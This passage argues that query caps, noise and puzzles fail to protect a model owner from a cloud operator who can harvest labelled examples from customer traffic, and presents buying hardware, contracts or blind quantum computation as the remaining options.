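Caps, noise and puzzles don't protect the owner from the operator, because they act on answers that the operator doesn't need to request. They may not even help against an operator who sees only the traffic. Every honest customer's job contains an input and its measured result, so the operator can collect labelled examples that customers pay for, without appearing in the owner's query log. An owner who doesn't trust the operator has to buy a machine, rely on a contract, or use blind quantum computation, in which a client with little or no quantum hardware delegates a computation to a server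 without revealing what it is.
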